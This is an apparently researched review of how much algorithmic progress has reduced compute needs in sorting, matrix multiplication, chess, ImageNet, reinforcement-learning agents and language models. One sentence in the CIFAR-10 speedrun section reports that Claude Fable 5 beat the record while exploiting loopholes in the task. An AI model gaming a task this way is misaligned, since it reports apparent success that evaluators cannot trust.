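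For some problems, mathematicians can prove that the number of steps any algorithm needs must grow at least at a certain rate as the input gets larger. Sorting by comparing pairs of items is the standard example. A list of n items has n! possible orders, and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain possible. Any method therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about 18.5 million for a million items. Good algorithms already need only about 20 million, so that number can hardly be reduced further. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that about half of the problems they examined already have algorithms with the best possible growth rate.

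The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, takes about n³ operations, and decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and outside researchers have since re-proved that result. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The company also formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Many researchers had expected the limit to be 2.

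In theory, going from n³ to n^2.25 saves a factor of n^0.75, or 1,000x for tables with 10,000 rows and columns, but this ignores constant factors. If the n^2.25 method's constant were a billion times larger, it would take fewer operations only for tables with more than 10^12 rows. Constants have been an obstacle in this field. Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 or its successors, which held the record for decades. Neural networks spend most of their computation on matrix multiplication, but a better exponent reduces the cost of training only if the method is faster at the sizes developers use.

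Accepting a slightly wrong answer can get around a limit on exact algorithms. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. Li and colleagues studied 118 problems and found that approximation saved substantial time in only about a fifth of them. The savings could be very large where it did help, and between a quarter and a third of the problems with no known fast exact algorithm had a fast approximate one.

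Li and colleagues see this as a reason for scepticism about AI, because neural networks also produce approximate answers. If few textbook problems have fast approximations with guaranteed accuracy, many functions that networks learn will probably lack such guarantees too. This is a reasonable argument about worst-case reliability, but a much weaker forecast of how useful AI will be. SAT solvers also lack a good worst-case guarantee, yet they solve many practical problems quickly.

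### Chess engines

Researchers measure chess programs by their results against each other, because the programs don't produce provably correct moves. The Elo system converts these results into ratings, and a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%. Grace found that the best programs gained about 50 points per year over four decades. Her data are noisy but consistent with better hardware causing about half of this gain. These programs searched through possible moves using rules that people wrote, unlike later agents that learned to play through training.

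Comparisons on equivalent hardware isolate the effect of software. Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was about 200 points weaker than the later Rybka 4.1. Many chess programmers estimate that doubling processor speed adds about 60 points. At that rate, Rybka 4.1 could have matched Rybka 1.1 on a computer about a tenth as fast. Other data in Grace's report suggest that a doubling adds 30 points or less, and at 30 points Rybka 4.1 would have needed only about a hundredth of the speed.

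Historical ratings are less reliable because hardware and software often changed together. In 2008, the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to much faster computers at about the same time as a new version of Rybka took the lead. The top rating jumped, and the association's list alone was not enough to explain why. The top rating also jumped on other lists that had kept the same hardware, but by less, so both changes had contributed.

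*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) estimates that computing power accounts for 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five areas, steady gains in performance required exponential growth in computing power.

Grace also studied factoring large numbers and simulating physical systems. Across all the areas she studied, she concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. She warns that this may be too high for algorithms in general, because people tend to report on areas where progress is fast and easy to measure. Gains from algorithms and hardware are also hard to separate. In factoring, for example, the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits per year, but the processor time used to set the records also rose about ten-thousandfold after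 1990.

*Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* proposes that the two contributions are similar in size because good ideas for algorithms are always plentiful, but researchers can test many of them only once computers are fast enough. If so, algorithms that do many calculations in parallel should keep improving as parallel hardware does, while algorithms that work step by step should slow down. Linear programming provides some support for this. In 2020, none of the leading solvers that Koch and colleagues knew of used graphics processors, the highly parallel chips that also train neural networks. Since then, researchers have built linear solvers around methods that suit these chips, and Huang and colleagues report clear advantages on extremely large problems, though usually with less precise answers.

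## How much less compute do image classifiers and game-playing agents now need?

Image classification has one of the longest records of any task for neural networks. The ImageNet test has hardly changed since AlexNet's success in 2012. A network must choose the right label for a photograph from about 1,000 categories. For game-playing agents, most measurements are of how much practice an agent needs rather than how much compute.

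### Matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown set their target at 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, meaning that the correct label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs. AlexNet reached this target after 90 passes through 1.28 million images. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network, reached the same accuracy after 4 passes, with about half as many operations per image, so it needed 44 times less compute.

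Five networks each set a new low in compute. A factor below 1 in the table means that the network needed more operations per image than AlexNet.

| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per image | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8x | 5.5x | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
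| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22x | 2.0x | 44x |

A factor of 44 is about five and a half halvings, which gives the 16-month halving time. If hardware had improved at the original rate of Moore's law, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years, it would have gained 11x over the same period.

Some of the decade's best-known networks are missing from this list. ResNet-50, from 2015, ended training far more accurate than AlexNet, but it needed almost twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11 needed nearly 40% more than AlexNet itself. Their developers wanted high final accuracy, but this comparison measures only the compute needed to reach AlexNet's level.

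For the same reason, 44x is probably too low even for AlexNet's level. AlexNet was the only network in the comparison whose developers had optimised it for that accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, it reached the target with 2.1 times less compute. For EfficientNet, the last entry in the table, one of the developers did run a new experiment for the comparison, with a warm-up (an initial period in which the learning rate gradually rises) of one pass instead of the usual five. Without EfficientNet, the largest gain would have been 25x, in 2018.

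At a higher accuracy threshold, Hernandez and Brown found almost the same rate. EfficientNet-b1 matched ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy with 10 times less training compute after four years, a halving time of 17 months. The compute needed to run a network fell at a similar pace. Five years after AlexNet, a version of ShuffleNet matched its accuracy with 18 times fewer operations per image, a halving time of 15 months.

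### A formula fitted to 124 classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu used published results for 124 ImageNet models instead of training networks themselves. They left out new versions of old networks, whose reported accuracy they considered unreliable, and networks designed by automated search, such as EfficientNet.

Their formula is a version for images of the augmented scaling law described earlier. It predicts top-1 accuracy, for which the network's first guess has to be correct:

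accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and compute and the number of training images are multiples of AlexNet's. One year of better algorithms raises C by 0.159. To get the same increase from compute alone, its natural logarithm must rise by 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, which means 2.8 times as much compute. The compute needed for the same result therefore halves every ln 2/1.03 years, or about 8 months.

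Erdil and Besiroglu's published estimate of the halving time for required compute is 8.95 months, averaged over many resampled versions of the data, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. That is equivalent to a compute saving of 2.5x per year, with an interval of 1.4x to about 10x.

Most of the measured progress saved compute rather than data. The yearly effect on D is small and not statistically significant. Resampling gives growth in effective data of about 1.5x per year, but the interval runs from 0.6x, a decline, to 3.8x. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that compute-saving improvements explain 4 to 11 times as much of the gain in accuracy as data-saving improvements.

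"Data" in this finding means the number of different images. Hernandez and Brown call fewer passes over the images better data efficiency, but a network that makes fewer passes still trains on the same images, so Erdil and Besiroglu's formula counts the reduction as a saving of compute. Many ImageNet networks also trained on the same 1.28 million images, so their results give little evidence of how few images a newer method would need.

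Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's, and AlexNet's low accuracy can't explain most of the difference. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest it as one of two reasons, because a low accuracy threshold makes algorithmic progress look slower. But their own formula gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy, which is close to AlexNet's level. Over seven years, that would reduce the compute needed by about 1,900x, far more than the 44x that Hernandez and Brown measured.

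Their other reason is that old networks run better with modern software libraries, so retraining them hides some of the progress. This can't explain much either, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library shortens training without changing the number of operations. The simplest explanation is uncertainty, since 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

### Why the threshold matters so much

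Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the halving time for several levels of top-1 accuracy. The last column converts their results into annual savings.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time | Saving in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9x |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.1x |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.4x |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7x |
| 88% | 0.7 months | about 250,000x |

This pattern arises because accuracy is σ(C) × σ(D) and σ(C) can't exceed 1, so accuracy can't exceed σ(D) however much compute a developer uses. For 2012 methods and AlexNet's training images, this ceiling is σ(1.783), or about 86%, so no amount of compute is enough to reach 88%. Reaching 60% takes slightly less compute than AlexNet used, reaching 80% takes about 100,000 times AlexNet's compute, and reaching 84% takes about 400 million times.

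By 2020, better algorithms had raised the accuracy ceiling to about 87%. This made little difference to the compute needed to reach 60%, which fell mostly through the ordinary yearly reduction. For a target of 84%, the gap between target and ceiling roughly doubled, and the compute requirement fell much faster. For targets above the old ceiling, the reduction has no upper limit, because the older algorithms could not reach them with any amount of compute.

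The huge compute savings at high accuracy are therefore mostly predictions about training runs that nobody could have carried out. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their formula may not hold far outside the range of their data.

Direct measurements confirm that compute requirements rise steeply at high accuracy. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) presents three closely related training recipes for CIFAR-10, a smaller test with tiny images in ten categories. Reaching 94% accuracy took 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP, 95% took 1.4 × 10^15, and 96% took 7.2 × 10^15, or 20 times as much as 94%.

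### Image classifiers since 2022

One of the two vision estimates covers networks up to 2019 and the other stops in 2022, but no newer rate seems to have replaced them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the nine-month figure for vision, and *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) the 16-month one. The research listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page since August 2025 is about language models, AI agents and the automation of research, and includes no new estimate for vision.

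Newer results come from CIFAR-10, where researchers compete to train a network to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. Jordan calculates that the best method of 2011, which reached 80.5% accuracy, used 26 times as much compute as the 2024 recipe that reaches 94%. More compute therefore can't explain any of the improvement in accuracy, and the saving at 80.5% accuracy must be well above 26x.

According to the project's page, *cifar10 airbench*, later recipes cut the compute needed for 94% accuracy by about a fifth, to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP, and for 96% by more than half, to 3.1 × 10^15 FLOP. A standard network needs 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP to reach 96%, about ten times as much as the best recipe.

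The record time for 94% accuracy has since fallen from 2.59 to 1.98 seconds on the same type of chip. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 improved on that record, though it also exploited loopholes in the task. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tried and failed to improve on it. These records are measured in seconds, so they include gains from using the chip more fully as well as from needing fewer operations.

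*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes AlgoPerf, a competition that measures speed-ups from better training algorithms across several kinds of task. It compares methods entered in the same contest, so a single round ranks them but doesn't measure the rate of progress over time.

### Go and Dota 2

Game-playing agents use reinforcement learning. They try actions, receive rewards such as points or wins, and adjust their networks to get more reward. Hernandez and Brown found two cases in which a later agent matched an earlier one with less compute.

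DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. About a year later, its successor AlphaZero matched it using about 8 times less compute, which corresponds to a halving time of four months. AlphaZero's full training run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and it reached AlphaGo Zero's level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so the total reduction is 4.4 × 700,000/390,000, or about 8x.

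The other case is Dota 2, a video game played between two teams of five. OpenAI trained its agent, OpenAI Five, for ten months. It then trained a new agent from scratch with the final design, which reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute. The two results were only two months apart, which implies that the compute needed halved every 25 days.

Neither figure is a good estimate of a lasting trend. Each compares two systems from one company over a short period, while the ImageNet series reflects the work of a large research community. In the Dota comparison, OpenAI had also repeatedly changed the agent's network during the first run, and updates to the game had altered its balance about every two weeks. The second run avoided these disruptions, so an unknown part of the 5x came from not having to develop the agent during training.

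Hernandez and Brown nevertheless think progress was probably faster in games than in vision. Even if Go efficiency had risen by only another 3x over the following five years, the total gain of 24x in six years would have been slightly faster than halving the required compute every 16 months.

### How much practice agents need

In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) studied a longer series of agents but measured samples instead of compute. A sample is one step in which the agent observes its environment, acts and sees the result. Samples are quick to collect in simulation, but a robot learning in the real world collects them slowly and may break, so the number of samples can matter more than the amount of compute.

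Dorner used training curves from published papers to find how many samples each agent needed to reach a fixed score. An agent that needs half as many samples has twice the sample efficiency. The study covered 57 Atari video games and tasks in which agents learn to move simulated bodies. The agent receives the exact state of the simulation in some of these movement tasks, many of which run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, but only images in those from the DeepMind Control Suite.

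| Tasks | What the agent observes | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | Images | 10 to 18 months |
| Simulated movement | State of the simulation | 5 to 24 months (average 11) |
| DeepMind Control Suite | Images | 4 to 9 months (average 5) |

For Atari, the rate of progress depends on the target score. The doubling time is 11 months when the target is the score of DQN, DeepMind's first widely successful Atari agent, and 18 months when it is the score of C51, a stronger agent from 2017. Progress looks slower at the higher target, the opposite of the pattern for ImageNet. Dorner considers the C51 figure less reliable because the record at that level changed only once in three years.

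The fast rates for the Control Suite also call for caution. The benchmark has existed only since 2018, and many of its early results came from researchers who were specifically trying to reduce the number of samples. If the trend for one of its walking tasks continued, an agent would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

Some of the progress came from trying to use less data rather than from new ideas. Older agents had used a lot of data partly because researchers had no reason to save it. By adjusting the settings of Rainbow, an existing Atari agent, researchers made it more than ten times as sample-efficient when data were scarce. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) reports that a simple change let DQN-type agents get the same results in games such as Pong with 5% to 10% of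 the data people thought they needed.

Efficiency also improved while total use of samples grew. Dorner found that the most ambitious Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game (about 39 days of play) in 2015 to 90 billion (about 48 years) a few years later. The best median score doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, and about every 23 months with a limit of 200 million. Roughly half of the progress in scores therefore came from more experience, and the rest from better algorithms and more computation per sample.

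### Why fewer samples can mean more compute

An agent can store its experience and learn from each sample many times. It then needs fewer samples, but it does more computation on each of them. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, give an approximate formula for training compute in agents that learn to estimate the value of each action:

compute ≈ 10 × N × B × U × S

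N is the number of parameters, B is the number of stored samples in each update of the network, U is the number of updates per new sample, and S is the number of new samples. (The constant is 10 and not 6, as for language models, because these methods run the network forward more than once per update.)

In their experiments on simulated robots, raising U reduced the S needed for a given score by smaller and smaller amounts, down to a minimum that further reuse could not lower. Suppose that doubling the updates per sample reduces the samples needed by 30%. With the network and B unchanged, compute rises to 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times its previous level. Sample efficiency improves by more than 40%, but compute efficiency falls by almost 30%. Rybkin and colleagues found a predictable tradeoff between data and compute, so the same algorithm can look efficient or wasteful depending on which resource an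 analyst counts. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) extends this analysis to the choice between more updates and a larger network.

In an extreme example, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) report in *Bigger, Better, Faster* that an Atari agent called BBF roughly matches DQN's performance with 500 times fewer samples.

| | DQN | BBF |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of experience per game | 50 million | 100,000 |
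| Updates per step | 0.25 | 8 |
| Total updates | 12.5 million | 800,000 |

The 500-fold saving in samples shrinks to a 16-fold saving in updates, because BBF makes 32 times as many updates per step. Each update also takes much more computation. BBF's network has 15 layers where DQN's has 5, and each layer is four times as wide as in the standard version of its design. This multiplies the operations in a typical layer by about 16, because both the inputs and the outputs quadruple. BBF may well have needed more compute than DQN in total, despite needing only two hours of play.

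Dorner considered this problem for the earlier agents. Many of the improvements required extra computation, but the versions of DQN that dominate the Atari data all had networks of about the same size. The trade-off is clearer in the retuned Rainbow. One version did 32 times as many updates per sample, so with a tenth of the samples it would still have used about three times as much compute as before.

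### Atari with two hours of practice

Since Dorner's study, research has concentrated on a benchmark called Atari 100k. According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), an agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, which is a little under two hours of play, about as long as a human needs to become reasonably good. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1.

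The agent EfficientZero was the first to reach human level on this test by the usual summary measures. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that its median score was 1.16, compared with 0.96 for DQN, which used 500 times as much data. But DQN had a higher mean score, and EfficientZero beat the human tester in only 14 of the 26 games. BBF reached a similar level two years later.

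These results suggest that Dorner's trend continued for a while. A 500-fold saving from DQN in early 2015 to BBF in May 2023 is about nine doublings in 99 months, or one every 11 months. That equals Dorner's estimate for DQN's level, although the later comparison uses a different summary score and slightly different rules. Nobody appears to have repeated Dorner's full survey. Atari 100k fixes the number of samples, so newer papers usually report higher scores with the same experience, and those scores can't be converted directly into a doubling time.

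Differences in compute are easier to see when agents train on the same number of samples. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, BBF takes 10 hours per game on half of an Nvidia A100 chip, or 5 chip-hours. IRIS, an agent that learns inside its own simulation of the game, takes 84 chip-hours and scores lower. BBF also performs about as well as EfficientZero with at most a quarter of the chip time, a gain in compute efficiency that sample counts don't show.

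Some newer agents save other resources. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports an average of 110% of the human score with a single model for all 26 games. An earlier method scored 114%, but it needed a separate model for each game and twice as much storage in total.

Other researchers have raised scores by using more compute. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five BBF networks and averaged their estimates of how good each action was. With 2 updates per step, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.96 on the same amount of experience, but training took about 8 times as much compute. Schwarzer and colleagues had already scored above 1 with a single network by making 8 updates per step instead of 2, which takes only about 4 times as much compute. The two teams ran their experiments separately, so the comparison is rough, but it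 suggests that the five-network agent is an advance in sample efficiency only at the lower number of updates, and probably not an advance in compute efficiency at all.

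## How fast did language model pretraining improve from 2012 to 2023?

The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues, is that the training compute a language model needs to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula to published results, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for image classifiers. Later work mostly builds on this estimate or tests it.

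The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and in a revised version later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The two versions give different numbers, and the researchers rechecked their data and corrected errors between them. The older numbers are still widely used, including in Ho and colleagues' summary for general readers.

### The data

Ho and colleagues collected results for about 410 models from 226 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They measured performance by perplexity on three standard collections of text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, made up of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, made up of newspaper text. The two WikiText collections have the same test articles, but WikiText-103 has far more training text and a larger vocabulary. Researchers have used these tests long enough that models from the early 2010s can be compared with recent ones.

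The analysis could use only models with a known perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, which left 231. Slightly fewer than half were transformers. Most of the others were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory of it. The researchers excluded distilled models, models that look up stored text while making predictions, and a few other types that probably respond differently to scale.

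One paper had supplied 14 models, but the main fit allowed at most three per paper. This limit removed roughly another 35 to 50 models, so the main estimate rests on fewer than 200, few of them from before 2017. Their training compute spans eight orders of magnitude, but about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. The largest runs today use more than ten thousand times the top of that range.

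### Choosing a formula

The researchers produced the 90 versions mentioned earlier by writing 15 equations based on the Chinchilla scaling law and trying each with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that pulls poorly supported constants towards zero. The equations differ in whether algorithms save parameters, data or both, and in which constants can vary between the three tests. Some also give transformers their own scaling exponents or let the exponents change over time.

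The preferred equation, "model 7", has separate constants A and B for each of the three tests, because some texts are harder to predict than others. It uses the same scaling exponents and rate of progress for all three tests. It leaves out E, the minimum possible loss, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Model 7 explained about 91% of the variation in loss among language models left out of the fit.

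Another equation, model 10, predicted slightly better, with an average error of 0.0485 against 0.0486 for model 7. Ho and colleagues preferred model 7 because it has fewer constants and gives one overall rate of progress instead of one for each test. These are sensible reasons to choose an equation, but they aren't evidence that it is correct.

They also rejected a simpler equation that uses only total compute and gives halving times of one to five months. It absurdly implies that a model with one parameter trained on 10^24 tokens would perform as well as a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens.

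### The estimates and their intervals

The table gives the median halving times from both versions of the paper, with 95% intervals. The last column converts them into annual savings.

| Version and method | Halving time (months) | 95% interval (months) | Compute saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, model 7 | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) |
| Preprint, ten best models pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 2.9x (1.6x to 260x) |
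| Published, model 7 | 6.1 | 2.4 to 14.8 | 3.9x (1.8x to 32x) |
| Published, all equations pooled | 7.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 | 3.0x (1.4x to 10,000x) |

The intervals for model 7 reflect only uncertainty from the sample of language models, while the pooled intervals also reflect disagreement between equations. The preprint captures less of this disagreement than "ten best models" suggests, because each model combined an equation with a regularisation strength and, judging by the errors in the preprint's tables, the ten used only five different equations. Ho and colleagues instead used the best fit of each equation in the published version, which represents the disagreement better and is one reason the interval is wider.

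Epoch AI's newsletter gives the updated result as 3x per year, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x. These limits match halving times of 22 and 2 months, which the abstract of the published paper describes as a 90% interval. The body of the paper once labels nearly the same interval 95%, which may be why the newsletter does too. The full 95% interval in the table has an upper end of 10,000x per year, which is not believable, and Ho and colleagues are also sceptical of such fast rates. The slow end is more informative because it is about 1.4x to 1.8x per year in all four rows of the table.

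None of these intervals accounts for errors that all the equations share. Every equation treats algorithmic quality as a function of publication date, which assumes that two developers in the same year have equally good methods. The researcher who led the original study calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's newsletter. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that it can bias the estimate if developers with better algorithms choose different amounts of compute.

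The intervals also apply to the average rate over the whole period, not the range of rates in individual years. The data are too sparse to estimate yearly rates reliably, and comparing progress before and after various dates gave no strong evidence of a large change.

### How stable is the result?

The researchers repeated the analysis with several changes. The table shows the median halving time in months for each.

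| Change to model 7 | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Include a minimum possible loss | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Adjust for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Use every model from each paper and adjust for their similarity | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Count repeated training text in full | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| The same, assuming one pass where the number is unknown | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Count repeated text at a declining value | 5.7 | 3.4 |
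| The same, assuming one pass where the number is unknown | 9.2 | 5.8 |

The last four rows are about what counts as training data. Model 7 uses the size of the training set and does not count how many times a language model went through it. Some papers reported 100 to 1,000 passes. Training a language model for 100 passes takes 100 times as much compute as training it for one pass over the same text, but model 7 gives both the same effective compute. Its effective compute is therefore not always a multiple of the compute developers actually used.

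Counting every pass in full is not clearly better, because a model learns less from text it has already seen many times. Ho and colleagues concluded in the preprint that the choice made little difference, but the corrected data support that conclusion less well. The 1.7-month result has an interval that includes negative halving times, which would mean that algorithms got worse, so that version of the analysis shows no statistically significant progress.

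A more direct check is to measure progress toward a fixed performance level. In the preprint, this gave halving times of 14.9 months for the level of Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. The published version gives only two, 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for a model called ALiBi. The researchers did not rely on these trends because each is based on a handful of models. But both published halving times are longer than the main estimate, so "about eight months" is probably better read as the middle of a wide range than as a measured constant.

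### The 22,000-fold figure

The paper is often cited for the claim that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient. Ho and colleagues got this number by extrapolating their estimated rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. They started in 2014 because the earliest model in their data with known training compute dates from that year.

A factor of 22,000 is about 14.4 doublings. Over nine years, or 108 months, that is one doubling every 7.5 months, which matches the pooled estimate in the published version.

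Gundlach and colleagues give the period of the 22,000-fold gain as 2012 to 2023, which is what the data set covers, but the calculation covers only 2014 to 2023. Over the full 11 years, the estimated halving time of 7.5 months would give a gain of about 200,000-fold, and a 22,000-fold gain would mean a halving time of 9.2 months.

Compounding over nine years also makes the figure very uncertain. The preprint's estimate of 8.4 months would give about 7,400x, but the ends of its interval, 14.3 and 4.5 months, would give about 190x and 17 million x.

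No pair of models in the data shows a saving of 22,000x, or even 10,000x. This is not surprising, because a direct demonstration would require a model trained with 2014 methods and an enormous amount of compute. The direct comparisons from 2019 to 2023 show savings of only about 5x to 100x, though over a shorter period.

The figure also doesn't mean that a developer can match any large model today with 22,000 times less compute. Ho and colleagues warn that some recent innovations may help little or not at all in small models, and that they have no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones. Small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this warning. The total saving at small scale was less than 10x, but extrapolating to the compute of 2023 gave 3,360x relative to an LSTM. The forum essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses those experiments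 to argue that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method, which counts growing benefits from old innovations as new progress.

### Did algorithms save parameters or data?

If the fitted constants are taken literally, almost all the progress came from data efficiency. In the preprint, effective parameters grow at an exponential rate of α_year/α = 0.004/0.068 ≈ 0.06 per year, and effective data at β_year/β = 0.036/0.040 = 0.9 per year. These rates correspond to yearly growth of about 6% in effective parameters and about 2.5-fold in effective data. In the published version, effective parameters shrink slightly and effective data grow about 3.5-fold per year.

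This split is fragile because fits that assign more progress to parameters assign less to data. The researchers also tried equations that allow only one kind of progress. In the published version, the average error is 0.0467 when algorithms save only data and 0.0461 when they save only parameters. Both equations predict about as well as model 7, so opposite explanations fit the data almost equally well.

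Epoch AI's newsletter adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes produced estimates in which most of the gains came from parameters instead. The result is therefore weak evidence that data mattered more.

### Tokenizers and test conditions

The researchers list several differences in how papers trained and tested their models. For comparison, they estimate that one year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%.

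| Difference | Effect on perplexity in an example |
|---|---|
| Predicting pieces of words instead of whole words | about 30% lower |
| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data | 32% lower |
| Undoing odd spacing and punctuation left by the preparation of WikiText-103 | about 10% lower |
| Moving through the test text in larger steps, which leaves less context for some predictions | about 10% higher |

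A 30% reduction equals more than three years of progress. Word pieces became common around the time of the first GPT models, so the switch to them could make algorithms appear to have improved faster in those years. Ho and colleagues argue that this didn't affect their result much, because most models on the same test used vocabularies of similar size and adjusting for vocabulary size barely changed the halving time. They also think a 10% improvement every year is too large to come from gradual changes in testing. This is a good argument for the long-run trend, but it is weaker for any period of two or three years, when a single change could make up much of the measured progress.

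Some of the models had trained on the text they were tested on, which can make their predictions look better than they are. About 85% had trained on the training portion of their test collection but not on the test text, about 2% had trained on neither, and about 13% had trained on both. When Ho and colleagues used only the 85%, they found a halving time of 5.7 months, close to their main result.

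Newer models also use more of the preceding text when they predict a token. By rough calculations, the yearly reduction in loss from longer context was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Some of this may be a real algorithmic gain, since new methods made long contexts practical, but the main analysis doesn't control for context length.

### One scaling law for every architecture

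The Chinchilla law describes transformers that use all their parameters for every token, but more than half the models in the data are not transformers. Ho and colleagues think their main result should still hold, because recurrent networks also follow scaling laws and many equations gave similar rates of progress. But nearly all of those equations have the same basic form, so their agreement is little evidence that it suits recurrent networks.

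The fitted exponents in Model 7 are also far lower than those in the Chinchilla paper, at 0.068 rather than 0.34 for parameters and 0.040 rather than 0.28 for data. The rate of progress is a yearly effect divided by an exponent, so an exponent that is too low makes the compute saving look too large.

The researchers considered whether leaving out the minimum loss E caused the difference, but including it gave similar exponents. They prefer the explanation that most of the models fall in a range of compute where their curve and the Chinchilla curve have similar slopes. The two diverge below about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and above 10^22 FLOP, so the estimate is least reliable for very small models and for models as large as today's.

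## How fast have language models improved when judged by benchmark scores?

Progress in language models looks faster when judged by benchmark scores than by loss. Benchmarks test models on tasks such as answering science questions, solving mathematics problems and fixing software bugs. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8x per year, an eight-month halving time, is based on loss in predicting newspaper and Wikipedia text. The main estimates from benchmarks run from about 3x to 20x per year, but their ranges are wide and overlap.

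The newest figure, from October 2026, is slightly lower, at 2.5x per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates to reach this central rate, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. It relies most on an estimate of the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The other three estimates are for training compute. The paper adds no new measurements, so the individual studies still matter, and they disagree by about a factor of ten.

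### Why researchers switched to benchmarks

Loss on old collections of text misses most of the gains from post-training. Benchmark scores reflect these gains and are closer to measuring what users want from a model.

Each benchmark is useful only for a limited time. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024. Scores that high leave little room to measure further improvement.

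Researchers combine many tests into a capability index. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on a version of the index limited to software engineering, so the ranking depends on which tests the index includes.

### Estimates from a capability index

Ho, Denain and colleagues used an earlier version of this index, on a different scale. The most capable models gained about 0.55 units per year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute had stayed constant, better algorithms and data would have added about 0.3 units per year. This corresponds to their main estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. Other ways of analysing the same data gave quite different results.

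| Method | Compute saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of compute estimated within Llama families | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| The same, for models with the best algorithms instead of the highest capability | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| Effect of compute estimated from all models at once | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Direct observation at fixed capability | 10x | 2x to 400x |

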